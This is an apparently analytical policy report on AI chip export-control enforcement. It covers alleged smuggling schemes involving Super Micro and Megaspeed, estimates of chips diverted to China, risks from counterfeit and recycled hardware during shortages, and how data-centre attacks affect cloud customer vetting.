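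Company-1's lack of capacity should have been a warning. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion corresponds to roughly 80,000 chips. By a rough calculation, running that many takes 100 megawatts or more, about as much as a small city uses. A company can forge an end-user statement much more easily than it can fake a power connection of that size. But adding a question to the know-your-customer form might not have helped, because one of Super Micro's own senior executives was allegedly among the people who gave its compliance team false answers.

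Prosecutors say the defendants then staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, where Company-1 was supposed to be keeping the real ones. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. Sun and another broker later set out some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates this second staging to December 2025.

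The Justice Department does not say whether the dummy servers fooled either set of visitors, so the case is not proof that US inspectors accepted them as real. According to Epoch AI, BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 well before the indictment, so officials may already have been suspicious. If the allegations are true, the approval of the orders clearly failed, and every later check was an attempt to find servers that had already left.

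The weakness in serial number checks was already public by then. Allen cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news outlet, which found that smugglers who had notice of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other servers. An inspector could have asked to see some of the machines switched on, a test that a replica would fail. But servers in a warehouse usually have nothing to plug into, which gives a buyer an excuse to refuse. It may be more useful to ask why anyone would leave expensive chips in storage for months while they lose value.

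Sellers' own visits may not be designed to catch smuggling. Epoch AI quotes a passage in which a broker who called himself William told reporters that a $120 million order had triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, who came to check that the equipment had been installed properly.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, as Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports, and his trial is scheduled for March 2027, according to MLex's *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged the company, as Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes. A review led by its board found no evidence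 that current senior managers knew of the scheme, Gerut (2026) reported in *Fortune*. That finding does not cover Liaw, who was a senior manager at the time of the alleged crimes.

The trade dispute is more likely than the government shutdown to have influenced the smuggling. The Commerce inspection came a few weeks after the shutdown ended in November 2025, so the shutdown may have delayed it. No official has said so, and even a visit in October would have been five months too late for the servers that allegedly left in April and May. In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Epoch AI thinks this made smuggling more attractive, and the busiest weeks described in the indictment came directly afterwards. However, the scheme had begun around October 2023 and was already growing, and Nvidia's more powerful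 B200 had just become available, so the sudden loss of legal supply may have added little.

A travel ban could make it much easier for smugglers to fool inspectors with replicas. If inspectors had to accept photographs or a video call, smugglers would need fewer replicas and could choose the camera angle.

Other governments are investigating parts of the same trade. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwanese investigators searched the homes of six people and some Super Micro offices, though the company denies that its premises were raided and says it cooperated. In August 2026, Taiwan then indicted nine more people for allegedly smuggling B300s, a newer chip than those in the American case. The Taiwanese claims are also still allegations, but they matter partly because the American case describes Taiwan as a stop on the smuggling route. Taiwanese officials may therefore hold shipping records and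 be able to reach witnesses that US agents cannot.

Cooperation is uneven, though. In November 2026 Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said it was investigating possible false declarations about server purchases and complained that Super Micro had given it only limited help. The company replied that it had been responsive to Singapore and had cooperated fully with the American and Taiwanese authorities (Mint, *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*).

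### Megaspeed, from first inquiry to blacklist

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company spun off from a Chinese gaming business, shows a different weakness. US officials suspected it early and gained access to the company. The Commerce and Justice departments published their account of the inquiry on 17 November 2026, and the trade news site MeriTalk summarises it. The last row of this table comes from *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, by Eastland and Diaz.

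| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for sales records |
| June 2025 | Commerce agents make an on-site check with Singaporean authorities and interview a Megaspeed executive |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sell list |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List |

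Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. The two departments have promised to prosecute any crime that "may have occurred", but nobody has announced charges. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the firms would become involved in diversion, a much lower standard than proof that they had been. The other six firms include a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which also denies diverting chips.

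Most of the public suspicion comes from a gap between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the number Nvidia catalogued at its sites. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023 and that Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000, or 37 per cent, unaccounted for. They may have gone to China, but some could have been in transit, in a building Nvidia had not visited, or with a lawful buyer elsewhere. Epoch AI considers it possible that anywhere from none to all of them were diverted.

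Nvidia's position seems to have changed. An undated AI CERTs article, which is not strong evidence, reports that Nvidia's internal checks had found no sign of diversion. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and recently set up a committee to oversee export compliance, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The denial and the decision to stop selling are consistent, because a company can sensibly drop a customer it doubts without having proof. But a no-sell list binds only Nvidia, whereas the Entity List would have restricted every seller, including Aivres, a server builder that Epoch AI says also sold to Megaspeed.

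BIS took 17 months after the visit to list the company. On the day of the listing, Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, said Commerce still had to explain why. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce. Democratic lawmakers opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the investigation, after press reports of a personal relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. They have not so far found that it did.

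The known dates rule out some explanations. A closed border did not keep inspectors out, and the shutdown accounts for at most six weeks. BIS was still adding companies to the Entity List until October 2025, so it could have listed Megaspeed in the ordinary way during the roughly four months after the visit. Agents had also already interviewed one of Megaspeed's executives, which weakens the explanation that criminal investigators wanted BIS to hold back, as they sometimes do, so that a suspect wouldn't learn of their interest.

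The 13-month pause in new listings, which coincided with the trade truce with China, could explain the rest. It is not known whether the truce made officials hold back from listing a company in Singapore. If it did, a trade dispute helped to keep a suspected diverter off the list, though it didn't prevent anyone from checking the company. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) suggests that such a pause is worrying because smuggling networks keep moving to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer of the companies involved.

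Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's purchases, because TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan and BIS had left out a footnote that extends a listing to foreign-made goods containing or relying on US technology. A BIS spokesman disagreed, telling reporters that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

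BIS seems to have the stronger case on the most powerful chips. It already claims jurisdiction over advanced AI chips worldwide under a separate rule, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. Since 19 November 2026, a firm like Megaspeed has also needed a licence for these chips because of its location. The listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse the licence. McGuire's objection still has force for less powerful chips, which the worldwide rule does not cover.

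### Chips that appear in public records

Court cases cover only people who were caught. C4ADS (2026) looked for smuggling in Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company registers, all of which anyone can obtain or buy. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly.

They found that Chinese universities and research institutes had acquired at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million. Suppliers without credentials provided the chips as part of much larger contracts. In the trade data, they found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They also traced Megaspeed's ownership and concluded that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

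All 50 shipments together come to less than 3 per cent of the $510 million of goods that allegedly moved in a few weeks of 2025 in the Super Micro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total. That is very likely, because its method could find only goods that someone had described truthfully, and so would have missed Hsu's "adapter modules". The study is good evidence that these routes exist and that some people barely try to hide them, but it doesn't measure how much moves through them.

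Comparing two countries' customs figures avoids that problem, since smugglers would have to deceive customs in both countries to make the totals match. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the average price in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or fewer if Chinese customs recorded black-market prices.

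Epoch AI says only that the gap is "consistent with" smuggling, and that caution seems right, because customs records often differ for reasons other than smuggling. One office may record where a server was made and the other where it was last loaded, or one may leave out goods that were only passing through a port. The totals would also include servers without any restricted chips.

C4ADS gives one total for the three years rather than monthly figures, so nobody can tell from it whether shipments rose during a crisis such as the 2025 shutdown.

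### Counting the chips nobody caught

Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China up to the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

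The estimate combines two calculations, one of smuggled chips leaving the legal supply chain and one of smuggled chips reaching buyers in China. Each smuggled chip has to do both, so the two totals should be about the same.

At the supply end, Epoch AI started from its list of alleged diversions. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list, and Megaspeed for 111,000. Almost 90 per cent of the list therefore comes from two cases that no court has fully tested. In simplified form, the adjustment for false allegations and unreported cases is:

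Total smuggled = alleged diversion × share that is accurate ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Its researchers ran this as a simulation, drawing the uncertain numbers at random many times. A simplified version with fixed numbers gives a feel for it. Count three quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the rest, which leaves about 191,000. Epoch AI assumes that reporting is about 80 per cent accurate, which reduces this to 153,000. Everything then depends on how much smuggling comes to light:

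| Share that comes to light | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 190,000 |
| 25% | about 610,000 |
| 10% | about 1.5 million |

These figures are close to those from Epoch AI's simulation for the supply end, which gave a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that spread comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which is mostly a guess. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25 per cent by analogy with tax evasion (25 per cent detected) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because a chip smuggler who is caught once leaves records of earlier deals. It puts the top of the plausible range at 80 per cent in its main text but 60 per cent in a note.

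At the buyers' end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so reporters can find dealers and talk to them. Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for much larger dealers during the H20 restrictions of April to July 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported more than $1 billion in smuggled chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median estimate of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

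Much of the dealer method comes from an earlier study by the think tank CNAS (2025), which also searched three Chinese online marketplaces. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called this data patchy and probably unreliable, since a seller who claims to have 1,200 chips may have none. Several sellers may also be advertising the same chips.

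Epoch AI then averaged the two calculations, giving more weight to the one from the supply end, to get its final range. The lower end of that range, 290,000, may be too high. It is above the lower end of either calculation, because when a simulation averages two uncertain numbers, a low draw for one is usually paired with a higher draw for the other. That is reasonable if the errors in the two calculations are unrelated, but both rely partly on the same press reports, and five of the cases appear in both lists. If those reports are exaggerated, both calculations are too high, and averaging them won't correct the error. A lower end of around 200,000 seems safer.

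The range could narrow somewhat if prosecutors at Liaw's trial show how many of Company-1's servers reached China, or if Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips are fully accounted for. Neither would settle the detection rate, because a better count of known smuggling does little to show how much goes undetected.

Serial numbers might help show how much smuggling has been detected. Suppose investigators obtained the serial numbers of a few hundred chips on sale in China and compared them with Nvidia's records of the chips in known smuggling cases. If a quarter matched, that would be decent evidence that about a quarter of smuggling had been detected. Biologists estimate fish populations similarly, by tagging some fish and counting how many tagged ones turn up in the next catch. The sample would have to be fairly random, and investigators would need to read the serial number stored in the chip because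 smugglers may swap the stickers.

BIS could also visit some buyers chosen at random, in addition to those it already suspects. If inspectors could tell real servers from replicas, BIS could use the share of chips missing from that sample to estimate diversion without relying on tips or journalists. The visits would take officer time that BIS is short of, and inspectors would find nothing wrong on many of them.

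## Do shortages let counterfeit or altered hardware in?

In a shortage, a lawful buyer can receive something other than the chip it ordered. This differs from the smuggling cases, in which genuine chips reach the wrong buyer.

Normally a manufacturer buys parts from an authorised distributor, which gets them from the chip maker, so it has little reason to test them heavily. When the distributor runs out, the manufacturer may have to stop a production line because it lacks one cheap part. To avoid that, it may buy from a broker it doesn't know, accept a substitute or shorten its tests. Snider (2022), the president of ERAI, a US company that collects reports of counterfeit parts, saw buyers turn to unknown brokers during the last chip shortage. Under pressure from customers, they looked for scarce parts online and exposed themselves to counterfeits and wire fraud.

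### The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022

Reports of fakes at ERAI fell by about half, though one would expect them to rise if shortages let in more fakes. Lee (2022) published the figures for 2019 to 2021. The later figures come from ERAI's annual reports, except the one for 2024, which comes from Supply Chain Connect's *ERAI's Annual Counterfeit Parts Report*. The later figures also include parts that failed a test without any clear sign of forgery.

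| Year | Parts reported to ERAI |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 963 |
| 2020 | 463 |
| 2021 | 504 |
| 2022 | 768 |
| 2023 | 786 |
| 2024 | 1,055 (807 without one US government batch) |
| 2025 | 748 |

The 2021 figure may be slightly low. Akhoundov's *2022 Annual Report* gives a 35 per cent rise from 2021 to 2022, which implies about 569 parts in 2021. The difference may be due to reports that arrived late. With either figure, the count stayed far below its 2019 level for two years.

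Buyers reported 101 cases of wire fraud to ERAI in 2021, up from 70 in 2020 and 17 five years earlier. Typically, they had paid a broker for chips that never came. This is decent evidence that the shortage pushed companies towards sellers they could not vouch for, but it doesn't show that they received more fake chips.

There are several explanations for the fall in counterfeit reports. Snider told Lee that China's pandemic shutdowns might have made it harder for counterfeiters to work, and that better fakes were escaping detection. Akhoundov, in *2023 Annual Report*, also thinks shutdowns the most likely cause. SMT007 Magazine, a trade publication, carried a further explanation: fewer people were at work, so they filed fewer reports and caught up in 2022. The count depends on all of these:

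Reports = counterfeits sold × share detected × share of those reported

If counterfeiters sold as many parts in 2021 as in 2019, the product of the last two shares must have dropped by about half to produce the fall from 963 to 504. If they sold twice as many, it must have dropped by about three quarters. Either drop could have happened, because a buyer in a hurry tests less and has less time for paperwork. The fall and the 2022 rise therefore don't show whether fakes became rarer or more common.

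Independent distributors and test laboratories supplied about 94 per cent of the 2022 reports, which makes this bias worse. A manufacturer that puts a broker's chips into its products without sending any to a laboratory generates no report. Companies also keep quiet to protect their brands. GIDEP, the US government's own counterfeit database, does not accept anonymous reports.

The kinds of part reported are weak evidence that the shortage mattered. In 2022, 62 per cent of the parts reported were still in production, compared with 36 per cent in 2025, although counterfeiters are often said to prefer obsolete parts, which authorised distributors no longer stock. The shortage could explain the 2022 figure if it briefly made current parts as hard to find as old ones. However, ERAI did not record which of the current parts were scarce in 2022, and Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* describes the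 number of current parts as roughly the same as over the previous five years, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 figure.

Counterfeits can do serious damage without a shortage. The U.S. Department of Energy (2025) describes a supplier who bribed one of its procurement officers between 2017 and 2020 to win $969,000 in contracts. Some of the supplier's power transistors caught fire and caused more than $1.8 million in damage, and the department later identified them as suspected counterfeits.

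### Nexperia and its Chinese plant

In October 2025 a political dispute separated the Dutch chip maker Nexperia from its factory in Dongguan, southern China. Nexperia, which makes simple parts such as diodes and transistors, had produced wafers in Europe and sent them to Dongguan for packaging and testing. The head of its Chinese unit says the plant had handled about 70 per cent of shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

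Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the US Entity List since December 2024, and the new Affiliates Rule threatened to extend the restrictions to Nexperia. The Dutch government then took control of Nexperia, fearing that Wingtech would move Nexperia's operations to China. On 4 October China stopped exports of Nexperia's finished chips, Jacobs reports in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*. Three days later a Dutch court suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as a director of Nexperia. Nexperia's Chinese unit declared itself independent of the Dutch headquarters.

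By 22 October, Nexperia had warned customers not to buy parts made at the Dongguan plant, according to Dutch News' *Nexperia warns customers over chips made in China* (2025). In its public *Update on company developments* (2025), Nexperia wrote of products delivered from the plant since 13 October that "we cannot guarantee the intellectual property, technology, authenticity and quality standards". A letter to customers applied the warning to chips with a week code of 42 (the week beginning 13 October) or later, as The Standard's *Nexperia unsure if and when China unit will send chips* reports. Buyers can use the code to identify the chips that headquarters won't vouch for, but they have to trust the Dongguan plant to have dated them honestly.

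The Chinese unit accused headquarters of sending customers false information and rejected its doubts about compliance and quality, according to SemiMedia. Pandaily's *Nexperia China Issues Statement on Wafer Supply Disruption* (2025) reports that the Chinese unit also said headquarters had stopped supplying wafers to Dongguan from 26 October. Headquarters blamed unpaid bills for the suspension and later said it had continued to supply wafers throughout October.

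Nexperia, which owned the designs, openly admitted a lapse in verification. It said it issued the warning because it could no longer see how the plant made its products, and it did not claim to have found bad chips. Each side also had a commercial reason for its account. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, has since said the Dutch business gained from customers who wanted a supply chain independent of China, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

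The doubt about the chips became more serious once the plant needed new wafers. In March 2026 the Chinese unit said it had begun making several of the parent's products on 12-inch wafers, a size Nexperia doesn't make in Europe. It did not name the supplier, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia dispute deepens as China unit launches independent chip production* (2026). A chip packaged in October 2025 may have been the usual product from the usual machines, but one made from these wafers is a different product. A customer can test whether it meets the specification, but not whether it is a genuine Nexperia part, because the two halves of the company disagree about who may decide that.

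Many customers seem to have bought from the plant anyway. The Chinese unit claims to have delivered more than 11 billion chips to over 800 customers since mid-October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers*. Honda had to suspend production at factories in China and Japan for lack of chips, and a customer facing that kind of shutdown might accept the risk.

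The two halves of Nexperia were still separate in November 2026, though Tilger says they could reunite. Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others for allegedly setting up a rival supply chain. The known disruption mainly affected carmakers. Nexperia says its parts go into virtually every commercial electronic design, which presumably includes AI servers, but nobody has reported a faulty server as a result.

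### Fake and second-hand memory

AI data centres are contributing to the current memory shortage. Manufacturers have shifted capacity towards memory for AI servers, leaving less for phones and ordinary computers. CNA's *Smaller phone and laptop makers dig in for years of memory scarcity* cites estimates that contract prices for conventional working memory rose by 93 to 98 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

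Many recent reports describe fake memory, most of them from consumers. *Fake DDR5 sticks with dummy plastic chips are the latest RAM scam* (Thubron, 2026) describes a buyer in Japan who cut open a memory chip and found only plastic or fibreglass. *DDR4-es chipekkel hamisítottak DDR5-ös memóriát* (Hardware Compass, 2026) reports that another buyer found older DDR4 chips relabelled and soldered onto a module sold as the newer DDR5, though this report is based on one buyer's social media post.

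The memory makers G.Skill and V-Color confirmed that counterfeits of their modules were on sale in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Counterfeit G.Skill and V-Color DDR5 modules hit Chinese marketplaces, impacting company sales* (2026). V-Color blamed the counterfeits for lower sales to some clients but had not examined one. G.Skill's representative said the problem had always existed, so the shortage can't be the only cause.

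Worn parts may be more common than outright fakes. Recyclers remove memory chips from old circuit boards, replace their solder balls and sell the chips for use in new phones. TechRadar's *Tech cannibalization to become mainstream* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that 3 to 4 per cent of smartphones will contain such memory in 2026, and 7 to 9 per cent in 2027. Another research firm, IDC, finds this plausible but has no figures to confirm it, according to Business Standard's *New phones, old chips*.

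Selling used chips is not fraud if the seller discloses it, but The Tribune's *Budget smartphone makers turn to recycled memory as costs surge* (2026) reports that some phone brands don't tell their customers. An engineer quoted there said the problem with a used chip is that "you don't know what it's been through". Thorough testing would help, but it uses up much of the savings from buying old chips.

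Some buyers respond to a shortage by testing more, at least when they know about the danger and can accept the delay. The Finnish phone maker Jolla, for example, stress-tests samples from every batch of memory to check for refurbished chips sold as new.

ERAI's count did not rise in 2025 either. Leaving out the government batch from 2024, it fell by about 7 per cent while worldwide chip sales grew by 26 per cent. Akhoundov suggests that AI parts, which accounted for about 35 per cent of that growth, are harder to counterfeit. This can't fully explain the difference, because other parts still contributed about 17 percentage points of the growth. Higher prices may explain some of the rest, since they raise sales revenue without adding chips. The memory shortage also became severe only late in 2025, so the 2026 count will be a better test.

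### Has anyone found a fake AI accelerator?

Counterfeiters can now make convincing copies of graphics cards. Thubron's *Repair shop discovers near-perfect fake RTX 4090 with laser-etched VRAM* reports that a technician at a US repair shop at first missed the fake markings on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer card. Somebody had polished the main chip, apparently from an older card, and engraved it to look like a 4090's. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* describes another supposed 4090, in Russia, on which a repairer found a dummy processor. TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* reports that a technician in China found older processors in three of the four 4090s he received for repair.

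None of these reports involves an H100 or another data-centre accelerator. That is only weak evidence that fake accelerators are rare, because the reports come mostly from hobbyists and repair shops, who seldom handle data-centre hardware. The closest hint is in ERAI's report for 2025, which lists Super Micro among the brands that first appeared that year. ERAI does not say what the part was, or whether it was counterfeit or merely faulty.

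Large AI companies are probably the buyers least exposed to fakes, since chip makers give them priority and they can buy directly. Small cloud companies that need second-hand accelerators are more exposed, and so are Chinese buyers who deal with smugglers. Export controls create a permanent shortage for the Chinese buyers, who have little recourse to Nvidia after a bad purchase.

### Which tests catch what?

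A buyer may receive a fake or worn-out part, a genuine part with altered firmware, or a part with a malicious circuit that somebody added during design or manufacture. Firmware is the built-in software that starts a device and controls its basic functions. The usual tests differ greatly in which of these problems they can detect:

| Test | Fake or worn part | Altered firmware | Malicious circuit |
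|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection and X-ray | Catches many fakes; may miss good ones and wear | No help | May reveal an extra part on a board, but rarely a change inside a chip |
| Electrical testing | Catches parts that don't perform properly | Rarely helps | Rarely helps if the circuit stays idle |
| Signed firmware | Little help | Blocks code without a valid signature | No help |
| Device certificate | Exposes a fake without a valid key; a worn part passes | Little help alone | No help if the maker certified the altered chip |
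| Attestation at start-up | Same as a device certificate | Reveals firmware that differs from the approved version | No reliable help |

Electrical testing catches fewer counterfeits than one might expect. Of the suspected counterfeits reported to ERAI in 2025, 24 per cent had passed an electrical test and 12 per cent had failed one. The rest presumably had no electrical result on file. Akhoundov concludes that almost a quarter would escape a buyer who relied on electrical testing alone, but two thirds of the parts with a result had passed.

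The true pass rate could be higher than two thirds, because laboratories often leave successful tests out of their reports. It could also be lower, because ERAI doesn't call a part counterfeit just for failing an electrical test, so the figures leave out some fakes that failed.

A signature on firmware proves who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The device checks the signature before it runs the code, which stops a broker from loading altered firmware unless the broker has stolen the signing key or found a flaw in the check. The check offers no protection if an attacker gets into the manufacturer's own systems and alters the code before it is signed, as happened with SolarWinds' software updates.

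A device certificate is the manufacturer's signed statement that a particular secret key belongs to a genuine chip. An older processor re-engraved to look like a newer one would fail a certificate check because it doesn't have the right key. But a genuine chip that has run hot for five years still has its key, so it passes. Simple parts such as diodes usually have no key, so they can't be checked this way.

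In attestation at start-up, the device computes a hash of its firmware as it loads and signs the result, and the buyer compares that hash with a list of approved versions. The buyer needs a trustworthy list, and the part of the device that does the measuring must itself be honest. A malicious circuit underneath it could let the approved firmware load, report it correctly and still misbehave later. (Attestation can also help to locate a chip, which raises separate problems.)

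A malicious circuit is the hardest to find. An inspector with a reliable reference picture might notice an extra component on a circuit board. To find an extra circuit in a chip with billions of transistors, the inspector would have to destroy a sample, photograph it layer by layer and compare it with the original design, which buyers seldom have. A clean result would apply only to the destroyed sample.

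The evidence is therefore strongest for fake and worn parts, which people have repeatedly found in ordinary electronics, though the cases here don't show them in AI data centres. None of the cases involves altered firmware or an added circuit, so both remain theoretical risks for AI data centres. ERAI's counts can't settle whether firmware is altered or circuits are added, because the tests behind those counts are mostly designed to find fakes.

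### What buyers skip in a hurry

Buyers who are short of time have the most reason to skip slow or destructive tests, such as long stress tests or opening a chip to look inside. They may also test fewer samples.

The chance of finding at least one fake in a batch follows the same formula as a buyer's chance of meeting an inspector, with the share of fakes replacing the share of shipments checked. If 5 per cent of parts are fake and the test is perfect, 60 random samples give about a 95 per cent chance of finding one, but 10 samples give only 40 per cent. If the buyer also uses only electrical testing, and that catches a third of fakes, the chances fall to about 64 per cent with 60 samples and 15 per cent with 10. The formula assumes that the fakes are well mixed in the batch, so a broker can lower the chances further by putting genuine parts on top, where the buyer is likely to reach first.

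Certificate and firmware checks are easier to keep up in a shortage because a data centre can automate them and run them on every device without damage. They would also help a buyer of second-hand accelerators more than inspecting the markings would. A buyer of smuggled chips may still avoid any check that contacts the manufacturer, since it could reveal where the chips ended up.

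## What happens to checks on cloud customers when data centres fail or come under attack?

Certificate and firmware checks can satisfy a data centre's owner that its chips are genuine, but they don't show what a tenant does with the chips. A cloud provider has to judge that from its records of the tenant. It collects many of those records in the building where the chips run, so an attack on the building can destroy the records as well as disrupt the service.

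### What a provider can see

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | Which company signed the contract | Who ultimately owns that company, or whom it works for |
| Payment | Which account paid | Who put the money in the account |
| Chips reserved | The type and number of chips the tenant may use | Whether the tenant used them |
| Hours | When the tenant had the chips | What the chips computed |
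| Power draw | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Which of several demanding jobs they were doing |
| Network traffic | How much data moved, when and between which addresses | What the data contained, if the tenant encrypted it |

A cloud provider normally can't see the data, code or finished model in a customer's training run. Customers can encrypt their files, contracts usually forbid the provider to look, and some recent chips keep data encrypted even while processing it.

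The provider can still make a fair guess at what the chips are doing. Thousands of chips running at full load together for weeks suggest a training run, while chips whose load rises and falls with the time of day are more likely to be answering users' requests. But a large scientific simulation can look much like training from outside, and none of these records shows what a model is for.

Avellar and Grunewald also describe a check in which the customer declares its line of business and intended workloads, and an auditor compares the declaration with company registers and annual reports. The auditor would question a biology laboratory that rents far more computing power than its research seems to need. They rate the check's effectiveness as low because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a front company whose business would explain the demand.

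### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iranian drones struck data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. AWS at first said only that "objects" had hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and caused a fire, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* quotes later updates in which AWS said drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and another drone had exploded near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and the water used to put out the fires caused more damage.

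AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centres meant to back one another up. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that the strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain. That defeated backup plans designed for the loss of one zone at a time. A customer with copies in two UAE zones, picked at random, had a one in three chance of losing both.

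AWS told customers to restore their systems from remote backups and move their work out of the Middle East, to Europe, the United States or Asia Pacific. It warned that recovery would be prolonged. More than six weeks after the strikes, Christian, a telecoms researcher at TeleGeography, still gave no date for full recovery, so the length of the outage remains unclear.

Banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem lost service after Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because it supposedly supported enemy military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment on the claim (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

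None of these four accounts reports that anyone misused cloud capacity, that AWS skipped a customer check or that chips went missing. None specifically mentions damage to AI chips. This is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong, since journalists and analysts covering a bombing would not ordinarily ask about customer screening. The strikes' effect on the checks has to be inferred from how the checks work.

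### What a hurried move could do to the checks

A customer who moves from one AWS region to another keeps the same account, and AWS has already checked who it is. Customers who switch to a different provider pose a greater risk. Christian suggests that large companies may keep emergency capacity with a second provider, such as Microsoft or Google. If a company arranges this in advance, the second provider has time to vet it. But if a bank, for example, first applies on the day of an attack, the provider has to choose between leaving it offline and accepting it with incomplete documents.

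An attack also makes suspicious behaviour look normal. A customer who suddenly takes a large block of chips in a new region might usually prompt a closer look. Suppose, for illustration, that ten customers do this in a normal week, one of them deserves investigation, and the provider has staff to examine 20. The staff will find that customer. If 1,000 customers do it in the week after an attack, and the staff pick 20 at random, they have a 2 per cent chance of finding the one who deserves investigation. The provider could improve the odds by starting with customers who had nothing running in the damaged region, since they have no obvious reason to be moving.

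If a cloud provider copies its usage logs to another region every few minutes, an auditor loses little when a data centre is damaged, but if the only copy was in that building, the record may stop. A training job that the tenant moves halfway through may appear as two smaller jobs in two regions, and an auditor who doesn't connect them will underestimate the size of the job and the customer's computing use. Billing records may not fill the gap if the provider waives charges during the emergency.

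But data-location rules require many government agencies, banks and hospitals to keep their data inside the country, so those that used the damaged sites could not legally follow AWS's advice and had to wait, according to Christian. The same rules may stop a provider from keeping a second copy of its logs abroad, where an auditor could still read them after an attack. Christian thinks governments may eventually amend the rules to allow foreign backups.

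Jesse Marks, a consultant, proposed in Semafor that contracts should allow critical AI systems to move to secure facilities in allied countries "within minutes of a disruption". A provider can't investigate a customer's ownership that quickly, so it would have to finish the customer check when it signed the contract and keep the check up to date, even though the move might never happen.

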